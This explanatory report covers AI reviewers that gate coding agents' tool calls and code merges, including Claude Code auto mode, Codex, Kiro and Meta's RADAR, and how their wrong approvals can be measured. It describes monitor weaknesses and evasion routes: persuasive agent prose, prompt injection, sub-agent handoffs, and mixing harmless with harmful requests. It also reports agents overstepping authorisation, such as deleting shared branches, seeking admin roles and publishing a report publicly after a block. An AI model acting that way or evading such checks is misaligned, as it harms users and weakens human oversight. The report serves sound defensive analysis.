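# AI reviewers that approve AI actions: how wrong approvals arise and how to measure them

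## What an AI approval gate is and why its wrong approvals go unnoticed

An approval gate is a point in a software system where an action cannot go ahead until a rule, a person or an AI model allows it. Rules and people have made these decisions for decades. In 2026 the makers of the main AI coding tools began using AI models to make them on a large scale, and most of the actions under review come from other AI models.

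The actions that an approval gate reviews come from agents. An agent is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that software runs in a loop. The model requests an operation, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next operation. Each operation, such as reading a file, running a command, fetching a web page or starting a second agent, is known as a tool call. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex may make hundreds of tool calls to finish one task, often with much of the programmer's own access to files, passwords and servers.

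A sandbox can limit the damage an agent does by having the computer enforce a boundary around whatever the agent runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex in its default mode can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands, with no network access. Anything beyond that needs permission from the approval gate before it can run. Most of these requests are mundane, such as a network call or a simple script.

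Approval gates also control changes to shared code. A programmer who wants to change a team's code opens a pull request (Meta calls it a diff), a proposed change that needs approval before anyone merges it into the main copy. The pull request dates from 2008. At first, according to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the merge button on GitHub stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved the change.

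The actor is the AI model that proposes an action or writes the code, and the reviewer is the AI model that decides whether it may go ahead. They can be two copies of the same model. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, so a separate agent with no task to finish makes the decision.

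### One request through a gate

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several of these incidents as examples. One begins with a user asking an agent to "clean up old branches".

A branch is a separate line of work in git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. A local branch is on one person's machine, while a remote branch is on a server that the whole team uses. Deleting a local branch usually affects only that person, but deleting a remote one removes the team's shared copy, along with any work that nobody has saved elsewhere.

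The agent starts by listing the remote branches, which changes nothing. It then writes a pattern to match the ones it takes to be old, and proposes a command that deletes every branch the pattern matches. The software holds the command back and sends it to the reviewer with the user's request (what else the reviewer sees varies by product). The reviewer has to work out what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. The effect is clear from the command, but the authorisation is harder to judge, because "clean up" could well mean "delete", and "old branches" could mean the ones on the user's own machine. Anthropic thinks a reviewer should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

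If the gate blocks the command, the agent receives a refusal and carries on, perhaps by deleting only local branches or by asking the user what they meant. If the gate approves it, the software runs the command and the agent correctly reports that the old branches are gone. Some gates have a third option, as in Amazon's coding tool Kiro, where an undecided reviewer refers the decision to the user (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

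The deletion in Anthropic's example is an overeager action, a step that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. The same command might have been right if the user had written "delete every remote branch that nobody has touched for a year". Whether it is right to approve the command therefore depends on the user's intention, which the command doesn't show.

### Four outcomes and four rates

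Suppose 1,000 actions reach a gate. Ten are harmful or unauthorised ("harmful" for short) and 990 are harmless and authorised. The reviewer blocks eight of the harmful actions and ten of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance between harmful and harmless actions is similar at real gates.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (10) | wrong approval: 2 | right block: 8 |
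| Harmless action (990) | right approval: 980 | wrong block: 10 |

Statisticians treat the reviewer as an alarm, so they call a wrong approval a false negative (the alarm should have gone off) and a wrong block a false positive. The table yields four rates:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate approves: 2/10, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that the gate blocks: 8/10, or 80%. It is always one minus the miss rate.
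- The wrong-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks: 10/990, or about 1%.
- The approval rate is the share of all actions that the gate approves, rightly or wrongly: 982/1,000, or 98.2%.

This list leaves out accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, because when harmful actions are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the gate treats harmless ones. The reviewer in the table stopped eight of the ten harmful actions and made 988 correct decisions out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 98.8%. A single line of code that approves everything would get all 990 harmless actions right and all ten harmful ones wrong. Its accuracy would be higher, at 99%, even though its miss rate would be 100%.

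The approval rate is hardly more informative. A gate that blocked 18 of the 1,000 actions at random would have the same 98.2% approval rate as the reviewer in the table, but it would stop only about 0.2 harmful actions on average. To know whether a gate protects anyone, we need its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it approves. We can't calculate that share without the total number of harmful actions, which nobody knows in real traffic.

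### Why a wrong approval raises no alarm

All 18 blocks in the example interrupt something. A user who wanted the action notices the delay or reads the refusal, and can often tell at once that the gate was mistaken. A wrong block usually does little harm. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, it causes a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. But even a small disruption affects someone immediately, and that person can complain.

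Two of the 982 approvals are wrong, but at the moment of decision they look just like the other 980, because in every case the command runs and the work continues. Someone who rechecked 50 approvals at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of drawing either wrong one. They would then have to recognise the mistake, which in the case of the branches means finding out what the user had in mind.

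Any damage from a wrong approval tends to appear later and affect someone other than the user. If the reviewer had approved the deletion, the user would have seen a shorter list of branches and been pleased. Three weeks later, a colleague might return from leave, look for some half-finished work and not find it. The colleague might suspect the server, a teammate or their own memory. Only a search through the logs would trace the loss to the agent's command and the reviewer that approved it. If the colleague had already given up on that work, no one would search.

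Other incidents in Anthropic's log would be even harder to notice. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. That may not break anything. By contrast, when an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database, a mistake could have had visible effects within minutes. People are therefore more likely to hear about wrong approvals with obvious effects, and the number they hear about is a poor guide to how many go unnoticed.

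The same imbalance appears in the data that companies have for testing their gates. Anthropic could use 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees' sessions to estimate how often its reviewer blocks harmless actions, but it had only 52 examples of overeager actions from real sessions. These came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or where it was flagged afterwards. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. An overeager action that nobody denied or flagged could not get into the set, so the failures that are hardest to notice are also the most likely to be missing from the test.

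OpenAI's figures have a similar gap. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. For the 713 approvals, the snapshot records only that the work continued, so it would look the same whether all of them were correct or five were wrong.

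OpenAI tested the reviewer for missed dangers on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous situations. This is a reasonable approach, but it is unclear how well the invented dangers match real ones. In live use, OpenAI tracks how often actions reach the reviewer, how often the reviewer approves or rejects them, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it flags most. All of these numbers can look normal even when the reviewer wrongly approves an action. To look for wrong approvals, OpenAI runs red-teaming campaigns, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to get bad actions past the reviewer. These campaigns have found cases where the reviewer could be misled.

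Approved code is easier to check afterwards than an approved command, because the change stays in the project's history and teams can track how often they later undo such changes (the revert rate). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) uses this rate as one measure of whether automatic approval is safe. The rate is real evidence, but a bad change counts as a good one until someone traces a fault to it and reverts it.

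### Adoption in 2026

Before AI reviewers took over, users who saw approval prompts accepted almost all of them. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Giri and Raina found a rate of 97.1% in a week of Kiro sessions. Other users had turned the prompts off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all presented the AI reviewer as a middle way between constant prompts and no check at all.

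Anthropic moved first of the three, releasing auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that in this mode "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". A separate model, rather than the agent itself, reviews each action before it runs, according to the product documentation quoted in Willison's blog post of the same day, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those three plans the following week, which extended the AI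 reviewer beyond programming tools.

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April. Trębacz and colleagues reported that by the end of that month it accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's use within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began to let its AI assistant, Copilot, submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires before merging a pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is a public preview that administrators have to switch on, and they can limit it to particular files. In 2025, GitHub had subtitled its article on code review "Why developers will always own the merge button". A person may still press that button, but another developer's approval is no longer always required first.

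Amazon launched Kiro's "Approve for me" on 10 November, also off by default. The same month, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that PyTorch, the widely used open-source machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers. The reviewer, GreenLight, is an open-source version of RADAR, Meta's internal system for approving low-risk changes. Nagappan put RADAR's total in May at more than 535,000 diffs reviewed and more than 331,000 merged. PyTorch (2026) had laid out its plan in May, in a playbook for AI coding. The playbook limited automatic approvals to people who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question, and gave trust in the author as the reason.

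On 23 November Anthropic began beta testing its own pull-request approver. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), each team writes an approval policy and stores it in a file alongside its code, and Claude can approve routine changes on its own where the policy allows.

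## How a model reviews another model's tool calls

Claude Code, Codex and Kiro send only some of an agent's tool calls to a reviewer. Each review takes time and costs money, so cheaper checks decide the routine calls first. The three products differ in which calls they send to the reviewer and how much information they give it.

### Which calls reach the reviewer in Claude Code

Auto mode puts every tool call through the same sequence of checks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the user's permission rules come first. A deny rule blocks any call it matches, an ask rule makes the software ask the user, and an allow rule lets the call run without review.

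Allow rules could easily have made the reviewer pointless, because many users avoid prompts by allowing every command that starts with "python", and a Python script can do almost anything. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands (text commands to the operating system). It put the share allowing any command at 5%, with another 43% allowing interpreters such as Python. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on. Narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test` (the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests), stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument that its author didn't foresee, and offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

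Claude Code then approves calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. It also approves edits to files inside the project folder because, Anthropic explains, the programmer can inspect them through version control. That safeguard isn't enough for some files, such as a script in the `.git` folder that can run by itself the next time somebody commits a change. Writes to `.git`, Claude Code's own settings and dozens of other protected paths therefore go to the reviewer, even when an allow rule matches.

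The reviewer also checks nearly everything else: other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file changes outside the project, and the start of any sub-agent (a second agent that takes over part of the task). The main exception is a command to delete the whole disk, the home folder or the project folder itself. When Claude Code detects one in a terminal session, it shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers.

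### Two passes over the same text

Anthropic split the review into two stages to save time. In the first, the model produces a single token (a word or part of a word) that indicates whether to block the action. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the model doesn't choose to block the action, the action runs immediately. Otherwise, the same model reads the same text again, with a different final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The software can reuse most of the computation from the first reading in the second.

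The second stage approves most of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged, along with a few harmful ones. The first stage approves most actions itself with a single token, so most approvals come with no written reasoning to check afterwards.

The reviewer can be a different model from the one the agent runs on. In March the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November the default was Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic had added a setting that lets users choose another model.

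### The policy the reviewer applies

The reviewer's instructions are fixed except for three slots that users can edit: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. The fixed part tells the reviewer to judge what an action would do. If an agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the reviewer has to judge the script. It also has to treat several commands chained together as one action.

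In March the default policy had more than 20 block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for instance, by turning off logging), acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By November the list had more than 40 entries, some of them very specific. One stops an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. Another stops an agent from launching another agent that runs without approvals or a sandbox.

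The policy has also become looser in places. The March rules blocked an agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. The November defaults allow pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, unless the branch's name marks it as a release target, such as `production`.

By August, Anthropic had added rules that the user can't override from within auto mode. Anthropic describes the order in which the reviewer now applies the policy:

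1. Hard denials block the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outside destination.
2. Soft denials block the action provisionally. One covers force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's shared history.
3. Allow exceptions clear a soft denial in routine cases, such as installing a package that the project already lists.
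4. An explicit request from the user clears any soft denial that remains.

In the last step, the reviewer has to deal with overeager actions. It is instructed to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" authorises nothing. To clear a soft denial, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Force-push this branch" is enough, but "you can force-push" isn't, because it names no branch. In one incident that Anthropic reports, the reviewer caught an agent trying to get a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

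Users can also forbid things in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer should block every push until that person lifts the ban, even if the agent judges that the reason for it no longer applies. The reviewer finds the ban by rereading the conversation at each check, so the ban can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space and removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

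### What the reviewer sees

In the March design, the reviewer read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed all tool results and the agent's other text, including its descriptions of its own tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. An agent trying to delete something might write that the user "implicitly approved it earlier", and a reviewer that read this might accept it. Tool results carry a different risk, called prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A reviewer that never reads the page or file can't be misled by these instructions directly, but it can often still catch the actions they cause. If a planted instruction makes the agent send a file of passwords to an unknown address, the reviewer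 sees a command that the user never asked for.

The agent still reads the planted text, so Anthropic runs a separate check on tool results before they reach the agent. When a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the check adds a warning but still passes the result on.

The drawback is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. When an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the example of the old branches, the reviewer would see the user's request and a delete command containing a pattern, but not the list of branches the server returned, so it couldn't work out which ones the command would delete.

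Anthropic tried two other versions before settling on this one:

| What the reviewer reads | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, agent's messages and tool results | More context | Worse results on overeager actions |
| Tool calls alone | Lowest miss rate | Blocked actions the user had plainly asked for |
| User messages and tool calls (chosen) | Can compare the action with the request | Can't trace where details came from |

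Surprisingly, a reviewer with more information did worse. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic gave no figures for the comparison, and its set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases, so each case changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points. It also reported only the combined effect of the agent's messages and the tool results, so it is unclear whether one of them did most of the harm. The result for tool calls alone is easier to explain, because a reviewer that can't see the request can't recognise permission and so blocks more of everything.

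After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the reviewer, Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, though still without the tool results. The reviewer then missed fewer of the attacks, so missing context had been a weakness. Claude Code itself now runs `git status` before a command that could discard unsaved work, and shows the reviewer whether there is any. The reviewer also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, and it reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent reads too. The software can therefore supply some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account.

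The reviewer sometimes still lacks the information it needs to judge a command. For example, an agent may ask to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If nothing the reviewer can see sets that variable, the reviewer's policy is to block the command. The agent can then write out the actual path so that the reviewer can judge the deletion.

This description of the input applies to reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action.

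### When one agent hands work to another

Sub-agents create a problem for a reviewer that relies on the user's messages, because inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instructions look like messages from the user. If the main agent decided on its own to delete every old remote branch and gave a sub-agent that task, the user would appear to have clearly requested the deletion to a reviewer watching only the sub-agent.

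Claude Code therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while the reviewer can still see that the idea came from the main agent. It can then refuse the handover. While the sub-agent works, each of its actions goes through the same checks as the main agent's. When it finishes, the reviewer looks over its work, because the sub-agent may have started following a planted instruction along the way. According to Anthropic, the reviewer now also reads the sub-agent's final report before the main agent does. A problem found this late leads only to a warning at the top of the report, and by then the sub-agent's actions have already run.

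### After a denial

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In March the refusal included a reason, but now it usually includes only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

Anthropic lets the agent continue after a denial because auto mode was meant to replace running with no checks, and users who had chosen to run that way didn't want interruptions. Letting it continue also makes wrong blocks tolerable in long tasks. Few actions are denied, but sessions fairly commonly include a denial. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions did at Gusto, a payroll software company.

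Each new attempt also gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. An agent inside Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, but an agent that looks for alternatives so readily may find one that the reviewer approves. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval.

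When no user is present, the agent has nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. Anthropic now lets the agent continue without the blocked action, which allows long jobs to continue but removes a firm stop on an agent that keeps trying blocked actions.

### Codex and the sandbox boundary

In Codex, the sandbox boundary determines which actions need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation (May 2026) lists the actions that trigger a review: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, browser visits to new sites, and calls to outside apps that need approval. The user must still personally approve any request by the agent to control another application on the user's screen.

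The reviewer is a second Codex agent. In April it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, though Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. The reviewer reads a shortened record of the session: the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request under review. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.

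OpenAI's code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, which introduced the reviewer in March, let an action run only if its risk score was below 80. By June, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a policy that combined risk levels with the user's authorisation. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical-risk actions. If the reviewer crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer, the action doesn't run.

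The policy text is public in the open-source Codex code. A company can replace the section that describes its own circumstances, and a user can supply a local policy, but the company's text takes precedence.

A denial comes with a rationale, and Codex tells the agent to continue only by a "materially safer" route or else to stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn (its work on one message from the user) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so without the second limit an agent could avoid interruption by mixing harmless requests with harmful ones. OpenAI also watches for agents that try to game the reviewer.

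The user can overrule a denial with the command `/approve`, which covers one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back through the reviewer, which now receives the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 7.2% and approved 99.0% of those. Including the actions that needed no review, 99.93% went ahead. The user was interrupted three times, whereas manual approval would have required 720 interruptions. More generally, Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex recovers from more than half of denials on its own.

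These proportions depend heavily on where the sandbox boundary lies. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI adds known development folders to its own sandbox and lets Codex reach expected network destinations without asking. A tighter sandbox would send more harmless requests to the reviewer and probably raise its approval rate. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine reviews to adjust the boundary rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

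Users can also widen the boundary too far. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

The published design may be slightly out of date. According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July.

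### Kiro's third answer

Kiro's reviewer can approve an action, block it or leave it to the user. Amazon added a fourth kind of permission rule, "evaluate", which sends actions to the reviewer and is less strict than deny, ask and allow. Kiro's *Permissions* explains that the strictest matching rule wins, so the reviewer gets only the actions that no other rule covers.

"Approve for me" comes with rules that allow reading and writing files in the workspace and running commands that only read information. Some other decisions are built in. Kiro always refuses to let the agent change Kiro's own permission files, and for file operations outside the workspace it shows the user the ordinary prompt instead of consulting the reviewer.

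In a week of use inside Amazon, Giri and Raina found that rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. Roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed needed no input from the user. It sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The median review took less than a second. If three steps in a row contain a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user and shows the reason.

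A third answer lets the reviewer avoid guessing when it is uncertain. This helps only if the reviewer can detect its own uncertainty and the user reads the prompt. People might read each prompt more carefully if there were fewer of them, but Giri and Raina give no evidence of this.

### Comparing the three gates

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
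| Never reviewed | Read-only calls, most edits inside the project, calls that a user's rule settles | Anything the sandbox permits | Workspace reads and writes, read-only commands, calls that another rule settles |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions, some facts about git | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | Not documented |
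| Who writes the policy | Anthropic, with additions from users and administrators in plain English | OpenAI, with text from companies or users | Users and administrators write matching rules; no documented way to edit the reviewer's criteria |
| What a denial triggers | Agent continues; prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Agent continues; turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in 50 | Prompts return after 3 steps in a row with a block |
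| If the reviewer fails | Action blocked | Action doesn't run | User decides |

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder of source code inside the project. In Claude Code, the command goes to the reviewer unless the user has a rule for it. In Codex, the sandbox permits changes in that folder, so the command can run without review. If the agent tries to send the same folder to an outside server, Codex's sandbox blocks the connection until the reviewer approves it. Claude Code can use a sandbox too, but auto mode doesn't depend on one. Codex therefore relies less on its reviewer to prevent leaks than Claude Code does, but its agent can damage the workspace without review.

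OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's messages and the tool results, while Anthropic removes both. OpenAI's reviewer could therefore see from the list of old branches that three of them belong to a colleague, but a planted instruction or a persuasive excuse could also mislead it. In Anthropic's comparison, the shorter record worked better with its own model and instructions, but that result may not hold for a reviewer built to read more. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same cases.

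The products also differ in how they resolve conflicts between a company's rules and an employee's. In Kiro the strictest rule applies, and in Codex the company's policy overrides the employee's. In Claude Code, an employee's allow exception can cancel the company's soft denial, so Anthropic tells companies to use a deny rule for anything that must never run. A user who writes a custom list of soft denials without the entry `"$defaults"` replaces every built-in soft denial, including the ones against force-pushing and production deployments.

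## How a model approves another model's code changes

A reviewer of commands has to answer quickly, because the agent is waiting and the command takes effect at once. A code review can take longer, because the change does nothing until someone merges it and usually doesn't affect customers until the company releases a new version. GitHub's documentation says a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, while Kiro's command reviewer typically takes less than one second. The code reviewer also has more information, since it gets every altered line of the finished change and the author's description.

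The reviewer of a pull request mainly has to judge whether the code is correct and how much damage it could do if it isn't. The author plainly wants the code merged, whereas with a command the hard part is often working out whether the user authorised it. A wrong approval usually lets a bug or a security hole into the main copy of the code.

Bad code is also easier to undo than most bad commands, because a programmer can revert the change. But reverting the change doesn't undo what the code did while it was running. If a faulty change deleted customers' orders for an hour, reverting it would stop the deletions but not restore the orders.

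### How RADAR sorts and reviews a change

Meta built RADAR because its engineers could no longer keep up with the code waiting for review. Nagappan reports that over a year, the diffs people merged roughly doubled in size and the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

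RADAR puts each diff through a series of checks, and a diff that fails any of them goes to a person. The first step is to establish who or what wrote it. Diffs from automated sources fall into three groups:

- A deterministic codemod is a program that makes the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing calls to an old interface with calls to a new one. Staff approve the program once, and its diffs then skip the AI review altogether.
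- An AI codemod does similar work with a language model. Its edits vary from place to place, so RADAR reviews every diff.
- RACER is an AI agent that does maintenance chores, such as removing unused code, from stored prompts called runbooks. At the time of Meta's study it was merging about 3,000 diffs a week, and 59% of its changes needed no revisions from a person.

RADAR next applies eligibility rules, which depend on the diff's source. Over the previous 60 days, a RACER runbook must have caused no production incidents (faults that affect a live service) and few reverts, and people must have rejected few of its diffs. It must also have enough merged diffs to make this record meaningful. Each runbook has a daily cap, from 10 to 2,000 diffs. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also bars runbooks with words such as "test" in their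 names, to keep automated changes away from the test infrastructure, where a bad change could weaken the checks on every later diff.

When a person writes the diff, RADAR checks the author's job and experience. Interns, for example, qualify only after 60 days. The author must also be linked to an on-call rotation, the schedule of engineers who respond when something breaks. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that already requires extra reviewers. It also excludes human-written diffs that a colleague has already rejected, so authors can't use RADAR to get around the rejection.

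The remaining diffs, except those that deterministic codemods produce, need a low enough Diff Risk Score. A machine learning model produces this score by predicting how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Nagappan gives the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. RADAR expresses the score as a percentile, so a limit of P5 admits the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk, and P50 admits the safer half.

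| Source of the diff | Does an AI model review each one? | Usual risk limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No | None | Staff approve the codemod |
| AI codemod | Yes | P20 | Staff check its configuration |
| RACER runbook | Yes | P20, or P50 with a strong record | Clean record over 60 days |
| Person | Yes | P5 | Job, experience and on-call rotation |

The limit is stricter for people than for the best runbooks, presumably because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a track record. Organisations within Meta can also set their own limits. One, which Nagappan calls OrgA, effectively bypasses the score for automated diffs and relies on the language model's review.

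That review is the first step that examines what the code means. The reviewer, called Automated Code Review, checks each part of the diff against lists of safe signals and risk signals. The safe signals include removing unused code, reformatting, and adding tests or log messages. The risk signals include logic errors, slow code, large structural changes and security holes such as exposed passwords. To approve a diff, the reviewer must place every part in a safe category, find no risk signal and have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

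This rule is cautious, but how well it works depends on the model. A reviewer that overlooks a logic error has no risk signal to report and may still be very confident. Nagappan doesn't report how often diffs with a confidence of 8 or more turn out to be sound. Reviewing is also harder when a diff changes what the program does, because the reviewer must judge whether the new behaviour is correct.

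RADAR uses deterministic checks as well as the model. These checks give the same result every time for the same code, and they include the automated builds and tests known as continuous integration. For human-written diffs, RADAR checks these results before the language model reads the code. They can catch a fault that the model would have missed, provided someone has written a test for it.

After a diff from an automated source passes, it waits for a period that Meta can adjust before it lands (Meta's word for merging), and a person can still reject it during that time. If a human-written diff passes the checks above, its author can land it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a diff that meets them needs no human review even after landing. The waiting period and the later review could both catch wrong approvals, but Nagappan gives no figures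 on how often they did.

### What explains RADAR's low incident rate

According to Nagappan, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by May and landed 331,720 (62%) of them. It did up to 25,000 reviews a day. The revert rate for diffs that RADAR reviewed was one third of the rate for other diffs, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth.

These ratios are good for Meta, but they don't measure the reviewer's skill alone, because RADAR takes only diffs that other checks have marked as low risk. Those diffs would cause fewer incidents than the rest even if the language model approved every one.

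Nagappan's example of the risk score suggests how large this effect could be. If the riskiest 10% of diffs cause 60% of incidents, the other 90% cause 40%. An average diff in the risky group is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an average diff outside it, before any review. RADAR's usual limits are much stricter than this 10% cutoff, and its eligibility rules exclude additional sensitive code. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap in incidents, though the published figures don't show how much.

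The runbook rules lower the rate further. An incident counts against the runbook that caused it, so the runbooks still in RADAR mostly have clean records. This is a sensible precaution, but it would lower the rate just as well with a careless reviewer. If Meta's totals include deterministic codemods, some of the diffs counted in the ratios had no AI review.

Nagappan calculates both rates over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't land. People may have reviewed and landed many of these later, and others may never have landed. Neither rate is therefore the share of RADAR's own approvals that went wrong.

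Meta could have measured what the language model contributes by splitting eligible diffs at random between RADAR and human reviewers, or by comparing RADAR with a gate that approved every eligible diff without reading it. The results include neither comparison. The model's contribution might be small. In an experiment on 12 GitHub issues, *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) found that review by another company's model, followed by the author model's revisions, didn't change whether the code passed hidden tests in any of 40 completed runs. That experiment is far too small to establish whether the same is true of RADAR, which is also used for a different task.

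Nagappan acknowledges the lack of random assignment and warns that unobserved differences between the groups could affect the results. The mix of eligible diffs may also have changed as Meta expanded RADAR. Reverts and incidents are imperfect measures because engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a sound change as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can also be hard to tell which one caused a problem. Meta tests code heavily and releases it in stages, so a company without those protections might get worse results from the same reviewer.

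According to Nagappan, domain experts examined the incidents and judged that human reviewers had detected none of them. This probably means a person would have missed those faults too. It is hard to say how much weight the judgement deserves without knowing how the experts reached it.

Meta later relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50, and Nagappan reports that safety remained stable. But the revert and incident ratios cover all of the more than 535,000 diffs, with no separate figures for before and after the change, so wrong approvals could have risen after it without being visible in those ratios. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31% after Meta relaxed the limit, but Nagappan doesn't give the earlier rate, so the gain in approvals is also unclear.

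The gain in speed is more convincing. The median time in review was 35% lower for AI-reviewed diffs than for human-reviewed ones. Nagappan also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long to close.

### Vercel's high and low labels

Vercel, a web hosting company, built a simpler gate for one of its largest code repositories, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that the average pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review.

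The company found that in those reviews, people left no comment in 52% of approvals and approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review was already "theater". The figures suggest that many reviews were shallow, but they don't prove it. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may also leave no comment, and five minutes is enough to check a small change, such as a new button colour. Neither figure measures how many faults the reviewers missed, or how many mistakes authors avoided because they knew a colleague would look.

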